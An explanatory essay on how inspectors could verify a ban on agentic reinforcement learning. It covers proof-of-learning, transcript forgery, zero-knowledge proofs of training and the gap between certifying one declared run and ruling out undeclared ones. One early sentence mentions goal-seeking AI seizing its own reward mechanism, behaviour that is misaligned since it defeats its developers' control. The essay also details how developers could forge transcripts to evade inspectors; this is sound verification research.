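# Proving a declared training path versus ruling out undeclared reinforcement learning

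## The agreement, the inspector and the two claims

A tool-only agreement is a rule, in national law or a treaty, that permits AI tools but forbids training autonomous general agents. It would allow a translation program or a chatbot that answers when asked, but not a system that pursues a goal for days across many kinds of work, choosing its own steps. Developers make such agents largely through agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model makes multi-step attempts at tasks and learns from rewards for success. The most direct form of the rule is therefore a ban on that kind of training.

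Enforcing a ban requires an inspector, who needs evidence of whether developers are complying. A developer can provide a lot, including a complete record of how it trained a model, detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the work. But even a perfect record is evidence about only one model, and the ban covers every model the developer trained, including any it didn't declare.

### Who proposes limits of this kind

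Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make much of the scientific case for tools over agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two components, a model of the world that generates theories to explain data and a second component that answers questions with probabilities. It would learn to explain events, whereas they describe reinforcement learning as teaching a system new tasks through goal-seeking. Goal-seeking worries them because a developer may specify the goal badly, or the system may learn a slightly different goal from the intended one or seize control of the mechanism that gives out its rewards. Their proposal is a research plan, not a draft law. They also warn that a model can pick up human goals just by imitating human text, so a ban on agentic reinforcement learning would leave at least one other way for agents to arise.

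The proposals in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) are closer to legislation. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would steer developers towards "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it lacks the full combination. Aguirre proposes caps on the computation used to train and run a model, strict liability for harm from systems with all three properties, and tiered regulation. Reinforcement learning itself would stay legal.

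*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions.

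Other proposals would restrict AI systems based on what the finished system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would also bar designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

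What an agreement restricts determines what an inspector has to do. An inspector can enforce a limit on capability by testing the finished model, and a limit on computation by counting operations. A ban on a training method is harder to enforce than either, because the inspector has to establish how the model was trained. Two models can behave alike and take the same amount of computation to train, even though only one was trained with the forbidden method.

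As of early December 2026, no law or treaty establishes a tool-only agreement. Governments have so far addressed only tests, incidents and principles. In September, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", but it does not ban training agents, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. In Paris in November, six governments and ten companies committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including growing autonomy, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris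 call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan to share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary announced one substantive limit, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That limit concerns how AI is used, so a training record would not show whether anyone kept to it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

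### What training leaves behind

For an inspector's purposes, a neural network is a file of numbers. These are the weights, billions or trillions of them, and they determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts them in small moves. In one gradient step, the software runs the model on a batch of data, computes a score for how badly it did (the loss), works out for every weight which direction would lower the loss, and nudges all the weights that way. In symbols:

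W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), D(t))

Here W(t) stands for the weights after t steps, D(t) for the batch of data, L for the loss and ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight. The small number η sets the size of the change to the weights. Practical training software adds refinements, but each step is still arithmetic. Inspection relies largely on the fact that anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings can repeat a step and should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

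During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A training transcript consists of these checkpoints, the starting weights, the data in order and the settings. In a proof-of-learning protocol, the inspector re-runs selected parts of the transcript to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

In reinforcement learning, the training data come from the model itself. The developer sets a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and the model attempts it. A rollout is the record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A reward is a number that scores the attempt, perhaps 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The software then adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring rollouts more likely. This adjustment is another gradient step of the form above, with a loss built from the rewards.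 Generating rollouts is much the same work as answering users. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues have in mind starts by distinguishing chips that run existing models from chips that train new ones, which is difficult here because reinforcement learning alternates between the two.

Another tool is the cryptographic commitment, a short code (a hash) that a standard program computes from a file. Developers will not send an inspector copies of their weights, but they can send this code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. If the developer hands over the code in March and opens the file to the inspector in June, the inspector can recompute the code and confirm that the file has not changed since March. This does not show that the file's contents are true, because a developer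 can also hash a forged transcript.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI work. The developer declares one model, with final weights W, and a transcript of 1,000 segments, each covering the training from one checkpoint to the next. The inspector worries that somebody copied the model and trained the copy with agentic reinforcement learning, in one undeclared run of a million accelerator-hours. That run would take the whole fleet ten hours, or 1,000 of the chips about six weeks, and would use roughly 0.1% of the fleet's annual capacity.

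What the transcript can support, at best, is an existence claim.

**Claim A.** There exists a sequence of permitted steps that leads to weights W. Formally, if W(0) are the starting weights and P is the set of permitted steps:

∃ s₁, s₂, …, sₙ ∈ P such that sₙ(… s₂(s₁(W(0))) …) = W

What the agreement needs is a claim about everything that happened.

**Claim B.** For every training run within the agreement's scope, none was agentic reinforcement learning. If R is the set of all such runs, declared or not:

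∀ r ∈ R: r is not agentic reinforcement learning

A does not imply B. Suppose the developer trained W honestly and by permitted steps, so that A is true. Somebody then copies W, trains the copy for ten hours with rewards for success, and saves the result as a separate file. W is unchanged and the transcript is still accurate, so A is still true, but training the copy has made B false.

Checking A more thoroughly would not help. The inspector could re-run all 1,000 segments instead of a sample, and they would all pass whether or not the weekend run took place. An inspector who put the chance of such a run at 5% before the check should therefore still put it at 5% afterwards. The implication also fails in the other direction, because a developer who has lost half its checkpoints may never have used reinforcement learning. B would then be true, but nobody could demonstrate A.

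Several things must be true before an inspector can infer one claim from the other. The first is that somebody actually took the declared path. A path to W can exist, and be valid at every step, without being how W was produced. Similarly, 12 is both 5 + 7 and 3 + 9, so a person who sees only the 12 and one correct sum cannot tell which numbers were added to get it.

The declared path may also be genuine but include agentic reinforcement learning. Claim A excludes this by definition, since every step must belong to P, but re-running a segment only confirms that it produces the declared results. Someone still has to examine the data and the loss in segment 740 and decide whether the agreement permits that training.

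The developer might also store the certified weights, W, and give users a different model. Claim B concerns training, not deployment, but if the deployed model has weights other than W, they came from a run that the transcript for W does not cover. Evidence that ties the certified weights to the model answering users, usually called binding, can therefore expose one kind of undeclared training, but not if the developer keeps the second model private.

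That leaves the other runs themselves, such as the weekend copy. No property of W bears on whether they happened.

### Four subgoals for an inspector

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, provide a way to organise the work. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and adapted it to AI chips. A prover (a company, or a government answering for its companies) declares which large computing clusters it owns and what it used them for. A verifier then checks that the declarations are correct and complete. Correctness and completeness each split in two:

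| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work is as claimed | The developer really ran the 1,000 segments, and W produces the answers users receive |
| 1.B | Declared work is compliant | None of the 1,000 segments is agentic reinforcement learning |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no undeclared large-scale work | The 100,000 accelerators have no million hours missing |
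| 2.B | No hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist | Nobody trained the copy on chips outside the declared fleet |

If all four subgoals hold, no large-scale work can have broken the rule, because all declared work complied and no undeclared work took place at that scale. Re-running a transcript contributes to 1.A and supplies material for 1.B, but it doesn't help with the two subgoals about undeclared work. Those depend on compute accounting (comparing the work the developer declared with what the known chips could have done) and on a search for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some of the subgoals if it only wants a positive claim about how someone used their chips. Claim B requires all four because it is a negative claim about all of the developer's chips.

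The regime also needs to meet its subgoals about equally well. A prover who wants to cheat will go where the chance of detection is lowest, so the regime is about as good as its weakest subgoal. Suppose an inspector would catch a false transcript 99% of the time, forbidden training inside a true one 90% of the time, and a hidden run in a known data centre 10% of the time. The cheat would choose the hidden run, so raising the 99% to 99.9% would be wasted effort. Baker and colleagues add the qualification that a prover might spread a violation thinly over several subgoals, with a little unaccounted work in declared data centres and a little more in undeclared ones.

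The framework's scope matters for the weekend copy because it covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues loosely define as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would do about 1.5 million accelerator-hours, so the inspector's million is slightly below the intended range. It is also very close to the prohibited level in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, performs about 1.4 × 10^24 operations in a million hours, just over that level. At 25% of peak, it performs 9 × 10^23, and the run would need approval but would not be illegal as such.

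Baker and colleagues leave the exact threshold to policymakers. For a tool-only agreement, that choice matters because claim B covers only runs "within the agreement's scope". If the threshold were five million accelerator-hours, an inspector could truthfully certify claim B even for a developer who had trained the copy.

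## Checking a training transcript and stating what a pass proves

The usual way to check a training transcript is to repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presented the first full protocol for this. The developer only has to keep a detailed log, without changing the model or the training method.

### From the log to a pass

The log contains a checkpoint every k steps, a list of the data used at each step, hashes of those data, and the settings (architecture, optimiser, loss and learning rate). The developer encrypts the log so that only the inspector can read it, then signs and timestamps it so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first. If the data are confidential, the developer can supply only the hashes until the inspector asks for a particular batch. The hashes are already fixed by then, so the developer can't invent a batch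 that fits.

The inspector first checks the initial weights, which in training from scratch are random numbers drawn from one of a few well-known distributions. The inspector runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer to compare its weights with the distribution they supposedly came from. The test is quite sensitive. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, at least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps on one network and after a single step on another, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. A careful forger can still exploit the tolerance in such tests, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023).

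Many developers start from an existing model instead of random numbers. That model needs a transcript of its own, and so on back to a random start. Errors build up along the chain. If each honest transcript passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time.

Next, the inspector chooses which segments to re-run. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), Jia and colleagues pick the segments in which the weights moved furthest. Honest training moves the weights in small steps, whereas a record stitched together from unrelated runs must contain a large jump somewhere. When they built such a record, the jump was far larger than any honest update, so checking the single largest update in each epoch would have exposed it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of catching it. The rule works less well against a forger who knows it and can produce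 large genuine updates to use up the inspector's checks, so Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks.

For each chosen segment, the inspector loads the reported checkpoint W(t) and applies the ordinary gradient step k times, using the data and settings in the log. This produces a recomputed checkpoint W′(t+k). The segment passes if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance agreed in advance. Each checkpoint ends one segment and begins the next, so if every segment passed, the inspector would have an unbroken chain from the initial weights to the final ones.

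### Why there has to be a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same segment rarely end on identical weights. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) reports that training gave different results on three types of GPU even with the software version, random seed and deterministic settings fixed.

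Jia and colleagues represent this with a noise term, z(t), in every step:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), D(t)) + z(t)

A small error in one step changes the starting point of the next, so the differences grow. To measure how fast, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on datasets of 50,000 small images for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, then repeated the training with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. They scaled the error so that 1 is the distance between two independently trained models.

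Repeating the ResNet-20 run one step at a time, restarting from the logged weights each time, produced an error of about 0.001. The error rose to 0.955 when the whole run was repeated without restarts, which put the copy almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Deterministic settings reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

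This is why the inspector re-runs short segments from logged checkpoints. The tolerance has to be larger than the honest error ε and smaller than the distance between unrelated models:

max ε(t) < δ < d(unrelated models)

The two were far apart in these experiments, even with only one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling the method to large models as an unsolved problem. Choi and colleagues also divide the error by how far the weights moved during the segment. An error of 1 unit is small if the segment moved the weights by 100 units, but a re-run with the same error confirms almost nothing if the segment moved them by only 1.

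### The cheat the protocol was designed to catch

Jia and colleagues had two situations in mind. One is an ownership dispute, in which somebody may have stolen a model and claimed to have trained it. The thief has the final weights but has to invent a history. The other is outsourced training, in which a model's owner divides the work among hired machines and wants to know that they really did it. In both cases cheating pays only if it is cheaper than honest work. If C(V), C(T) and C(A) are the expected costs of verifying, training honestly and forging a transcript, the protocol aims for

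C(V) ≤ C(T) ≤ C(A)

Under their definitions, a forger who uses as many resources as honest training would have needed counts as "honest", because forging then gains nothing. They support the second inequality with experiments and a conjecture but don't prove it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports that later researchers found forgeries that took few resources to make.

Unlike a thief, a government or company hiding a training run may be willing to spend more than the training cost to keep the run secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a paper on verifying rules on large training runs, allows for an adversary who would spend double. Such a developer also has the genuine transcript, which a thief lacks. This does not settle whether it could construct a second valid path to the same weights.

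A more basic difference is how the inspector gets the transcript. In an ownership dispute, the claimant volunteers a record because it wants to be linked to the model. In outsourced training, the owner assigned the jobs and knows how many records should come back. An inspector under a tool-only agreement has neither advantage, because a developer with a forbidden run would prefer to submit nothing about it and the inspector doesn't know how many transcripts to expect.

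### What a sample of segments can find

An inspector could re-run every segment, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, as Choi and colleagues point out. So the inspector samples. Take the developer from the earlier example, whose transcript has 1,000 segments, and suppose that 10 of them are false, meaning that a re-run would miss the reported checkpoint by more than δ. The developer commits to the transcript first, and then the inspector picks n segments at random. The probability of missing all 10 false ones is

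P(miss) = C(990, n) / C(1000, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 258 this is 0.0498, so the inspector has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The number of checks depends heavily on how much of the record is false:

| False segments among the 1,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
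| 1 | 950 |
| None, but an undeclared run took place | No number is enough |

The bottom row describes the weekend copy, which makes none of the 1,000 declared segments false. The formula becomes C(1000, n) / C(1000, n), which is 1 for every n, so the chance of finding the run is zero even if the inspector checks every segment.

Even for the declared run, 258 checks would repeat about a quarter of the training. Shorter segments would reduce that work. If the developer cut the same run into 100,000 segments and 1% were false, about 300 checks would give the same 95% chance of catching a false segment and repeat only 0.3% of the training. But the developer would have to store far more. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints need 810 terabytes and 100,000 need 81 petabytes. These figures exclude the optimiser's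 internal state, which the inspector also needs for a re-run with most modern optimisers.

Re-running also exposes the developer's secrets. By Jia and colleagues' formula for data exposure, an inspector who re-ran 3% of the steps in each of 200 epochs would see 99.8% of the training data. Shavit suggests running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer would hand over only hashes at first, load the real files into the cluster later, and let the inspector learn whether the hashes matched and the re-runs passed. Building such a cluster could be difficult because it has to reproduce training on the developer's hardware closely enough to stay within the tolerance.

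### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep its files private, because the proof convinces an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing the private inputs. According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, proofs of training usually show that the final model came from committed data and a random seed through a given training process. The guarantee rests on cryptography. In their review of the field, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note that re-running checkpoints provides only statistical assurance.

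The obstacle is cost. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to a model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. The proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are poorly suited to, and have to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, those values and the working data take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, which the chip has to process layer by layer.

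Some researchers reduce the computation by proving an easier statement. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to a finished model. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it proves only the model's test score. Two models could get the same score even if only one had been through reinforcement learning, so an inspector who receives a "proof of training" has to check what it proves.

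In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) aim to prove the training itself for the largest models. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and argue that a different design could reduce the overhead on training to a few percent.

Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash:

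h = H(H(specification) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(W(0)))

H is a hash function and ∥ means joining two items end to end. The specification describes the architecture, the optimiser, the order of the data and the numerical precision. R is a Merkle root, the top of a tree of hashes. The developer can later reveal one entry, such as a training document, and use R to prove that it was in the tree all along without revealing the others. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain so that it can't alter earlier ones unnoticed. Network taps on the cables between machines hash the traffic, which gives the inspector a separate record.

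The inspector first picks data at random, and the developer proves that one complete training step on that data follows the specification. Later the inspector picks more steps, and the developer has to prove that they match both the published hashes and the network record. The developer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum number of operations, and each proof then includes a running total.

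The proofs take less computation than older ones because they don't repeat the whole calculation. The developer re-runs the chosen step on its own chips and passes the results to a checking program, which recomputes randomly chosen entries. If 1% of the entries in a table of results are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

There is also no tolerance δ, so every calculation has to match to the last bit, and the chips must add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the texts. The slowdown accounts for most of the total overhead, which they put at 2–10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs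 about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A mixed programme of about 10,600 checks, most of them small, would cost about $326,000.

Most of these figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of each training step that computes how to change the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and if such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding proposal for the next stage, one of the three researchers says the project would most likely fail by finding only robust protocols that cost too much or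 affordable ones that attackers can break. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B", with evaluating evidence on isolated machines as the preferred approach for now.

The design also covers only dense pre-training, in which a model learns from a large fixed collection of data and uses all of its weights at every step. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning after pre-training either. This is the worst omission for a tool-only agreement, because developers usually train agents at that stage.

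Reinforcement learning is harder to fit in because the model produces its own training data, and a developer can't commit to rollouts that don't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the random seeds, sampling settings and reward rule, so the checking program can confirm that each stored rollout is the one the model would have produced. They would begin with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed test can score. Rollouts from an agent that uses live websites would be harder to check, since no seed determines what a website sent back.

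### A stronger proof of claim A

If researchers solved all thirteen problems and somebody confirmed that the agreement permits the steps in the transcript, the inspector could be much surer of claim A, that a sequence of permitted steps leads to W. The present design would still rely on sampling. An inspector who sampled 1,000 steps would miss a transcript in which 1% of the steps are false only about 4 times in 100,000, but would miss a single false step in a run of 100,000 steps about 99% of the time. A future version that proved every step could avoid these misses.

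None of this would make claim B, that no run in scope was agentic reinforcement learning, any more likely. Xia and colleagues explain that a valid proof certifies only the relation written into it. Here, that relation concerns the run the developer committed to with the hash h. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe what they prove as "execution-conformance to a declared training-execution relation".

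One feature of their proposal could easily pass for claim B. A developer may commit in advance that a run will contain no reinforcement learning phase, and the proofs would then enforce this. If r₀ is the declared run, the commitment is

∀ t ∈ r₀: step t is not reinforcement learning

This covers every step of one run, but claim B covers every run. Whoever trained the weekend copy published no hash and made no commitment for it, and the proofs for r₀ would still be valid on Monday.

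The same applies to a proposal in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) to use proof-of-learning to show that a developer trained a model only on data from a public trust. Proving this negative claim would be valuable, but the claim covers only that one model. Shavit says that publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs would not prove that companies "hadn't also" trained undisclosed models.

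### What the network taps add

The taps do give some evidence of undeclared work, because they record whatever crosses the cables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include them mainly to stop a developer from publishing consistent hashes for calculations that never happened. But machines that train a model together exchange results at every step, so the taps also show roughly how many steps were run. If the developer declared 100,000 steps and the taps recorded exchanges for 120,000, the transcript is incomplete.

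An inspector who kept taps on every cable in a cluster all year could also look for traffic that no transcript explains. The weekend copy would probably leave some, since a million accelerator-hours of work would take a single eight-chip machine about 14 years. However, the proposed taps don't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine, or any traffic in a data centre where the inspector hasn't installed them. How much they contribute to claim B therefore depends on how many of the developer's machines they cover and for how long, not on the strength of the proofs.

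### What the verifier may write

After a pass, it would be natural to write that the developer trained the model as declared, without reinforcement learning. The re-runs don't support that, because nobody has yet established that the developer took the declared path or read the data and the loss for signs of reinforcement learning. The finding should also name the weights by their hash, so that no reader takes it to cover the developer's other models. For the example with 258 checks, the verifier may write:

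> In the transcript declared for the weights with hash H, the starting weights passed the test for randomness. The verifier chose 258 of the transcript's 1,000 segments at random, and all of them reproduced their reported checkpoints within tolerance δ. If ten or more of the 1,000 segments would fail this reproduction test, the sample had at least a 95% chance of including one of them.

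## Establishing that the declared path was the one taken

If a segment passes a re-run, the declared data and settings could have turned one checkpoint into the next. But the developer could still have trained on something else and written the record afterwards. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) equates reproducing a computation with showing that it is plausible.

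An inspector who knows that a declared training record could have produced the weights W can establish that it did in two ways. If only one record can produce W, then a declared record that produces W must be the true one. Otherwise, the inspector can make the developer commit to parts of the record before anyone knows the final weights, so that the developer can't tailor those parts to fit them.

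### Stricter standards than proof-of-learning

A developer under a tool-only agreement has the true training history, unlike a thief in an ownership dispute, and may only need to alter the incriminating part.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit therefore defines a harder task called proof-of-training-transcript. It consists of rules for how the developer trains and reports, and a test that the inspector runs. The test must accept a true transcript with high probability. It must also prevent anyone using less than some large amount of computing time, F, from reliably turning the true transcript into a substantially different one that passes. "Substantially different" means that the data or the settings differ by more than an agreed amount. The inspector wants a test that takes little computation to run and has a very large F.

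Choi and colleagues define a closely related task, proof-of-training-data. A forgery is any record that declares a dataset D when the developer trained on a different dataset, D*. The test must reject forgeries with high probability, no matter how much computation the developer could feasibly use to produce them.

| | Proof-of-learning | Proof-of-training-data | Proof-of-training-transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
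| What the developer has to show | It did the work of training | Which data produced the weights | Which data and settings produced the weights |
| What a cheat starts with | The final weights | The true transcript | The true transcript |
| What a cheat can spend | Less than honest training costs | Any feasible amount | More than honest training costs, up to F |

The settings matter for a tool-only agreement because they include the loss, which is where rewards enter the calculation. Shavit says an inspector could see from a verified transcript what share of training steps used reinforcement learning. Under the definition by Choi and colleagues, a developer who declared all of its data truthfully but misdescribed the loss would not have committed a forgery.

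Choi and colleagues break their task down into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a second dataset that would also lead to W through honest training and a valid series of checkpoints, even with a lot of time to look for one.
- **Faithfulness:** if the declared checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data, the inspector can detect it.

Re-running segments tests faithfulness but not uniqueness, since a second valid history would also pass every re-run. In the extreme case, a developer could declare that W was the random starting point and that no training took place. That record would pass because it has no steps to re-run. The rules therefore have to restrict which runs count as acceptable.

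### Tying the starting weights and data order to the data

To get uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take two choices away from the developer, the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a seed that depends on every item in the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₙ) ∥ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training items, and r is a 32-bit number the developer picks so that it can do several runs on the same data. Public random-number generators turn the seed s into starting weights and a data order. The inspector can repeat this calculation from the hashes alone.

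If the developer later leaves a document out of the declared dataset to hide that it was used, the seed changes. This changes the starting weights and the order of the other documents, so the old checkpoints no longer match the declared run. The developer also can't design data to push the weights in a convenient direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches each item.

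This defence rests partly on an informal argument. Choi and colleagues reason that training a large network can lead to a vast number of different final weights, so a developer would have to try an impractical number of seeds to find one that leads to a chosen W. They note that the defence fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point. The defence also requires all the data to exist in advance, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts.

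### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

For faithfulness, Choi and colleagues added a test that is much cheaper than re-running. It uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on text d)

where a higher number means that the checkpoint W remembers d better. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the memory of each segment's data was strongest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. An inspector can therefore take a checkpoint, measure its loss on a few of the declared texts, and see whether it recently trained on them.

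The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose publisher released the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. However, it weakened towards the end of training.

The new tests can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. That figure assumes loss calculations on a number of texts equal to 4% of the training data, each taking a third as much compute as a training calculation (0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013). For a $100 million training run, the tests would cost about $1.3 million, excluding any segments the inspector re-runs.

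The memorisation test can show that a developer skipped data it claimed to use, but not that it used data it didn't declare, because the inspector doesn't know which texts to try. This is a serious weakness when looking for undeclared reinforcement learning, which is training the developer did and left out of the record. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a run, the test showed no difference. Re-running the segment did expose the addition, even when the extra data was only 5% of the segment and came from a different source. But the inspector has to pick the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments could escape detection.

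Those experiments date from 2023. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found the memorisation test unreliable for added data. Their own system stores a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training update, and it replays a random sample of updates to check them. With 1% of updates replayed, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the quantities that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest test, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

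A record made during the run is much better evidence of what happened than one assembled later. However, Liu and Sharma assume that the inspector has the complete starting state, and their practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a small obfuscated program on its own machines. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, which is the use they have in mind, but it's a lot to assume about a government.

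*SciCheck* (2026) gets some of the same benefit more simply. The person training the model commits to checkpoints at the end of each epoch, and a public source afterwards produces the random numbers that determine which segments to re-run. Nobody can know in advance which segments will be chosen. *SciCheck* keeps the re-runs because statistical tests alone can't show that anybody carried out the computation.

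Researchers have repeatedly fooled earlier versions of these protocols. Choi and colleagues report that their combined tests address every attack known at the time, but they expect others to find new attacks.

### Whether different data can give the same weights

The most direct challenge to uniqueness comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data. Under European privacy law, a person can ask a company to delete their data, and the company may have to show that its model no longer depends on that data. One obvious proof would be a training log in which the data never appear.

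Thudi and colleagues argue that such a log can't prove it. Each training step uses the average of the gradients for a whole batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average, just as 4 and 6 have the same average as 2 and 8. A company could keep every checkpoint and replace only the batches that contain the unwanted data. In symbols, the forgery turns the log

(W(0), D(0)), (W(1), D(1)), … into (W(0), D′(0)), (W(1), D′(1)), …

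where each replacement batch D′(t) leads from W(t) to within the tolerance of W(t+1). The weights are the same in both logs, so no examination of the weights can show which one is true. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete training trajectory cannot formally prove the absence of certain data. In their view, a company can only offer auditable evidence that it ran a particular procedure, and somebody outside has to be able to scrutinise that procedure.

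In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) put this into practice. They considered a company accused of training on a particular item because of a statistical test of its model. The company replies with a training log that omits the item but leads to the same model. The researchers could produce valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They could not do it for outliers, which are too unlike the rest of the dataset to have substitutes, and they proved that it is impossible for outliers in linear models.

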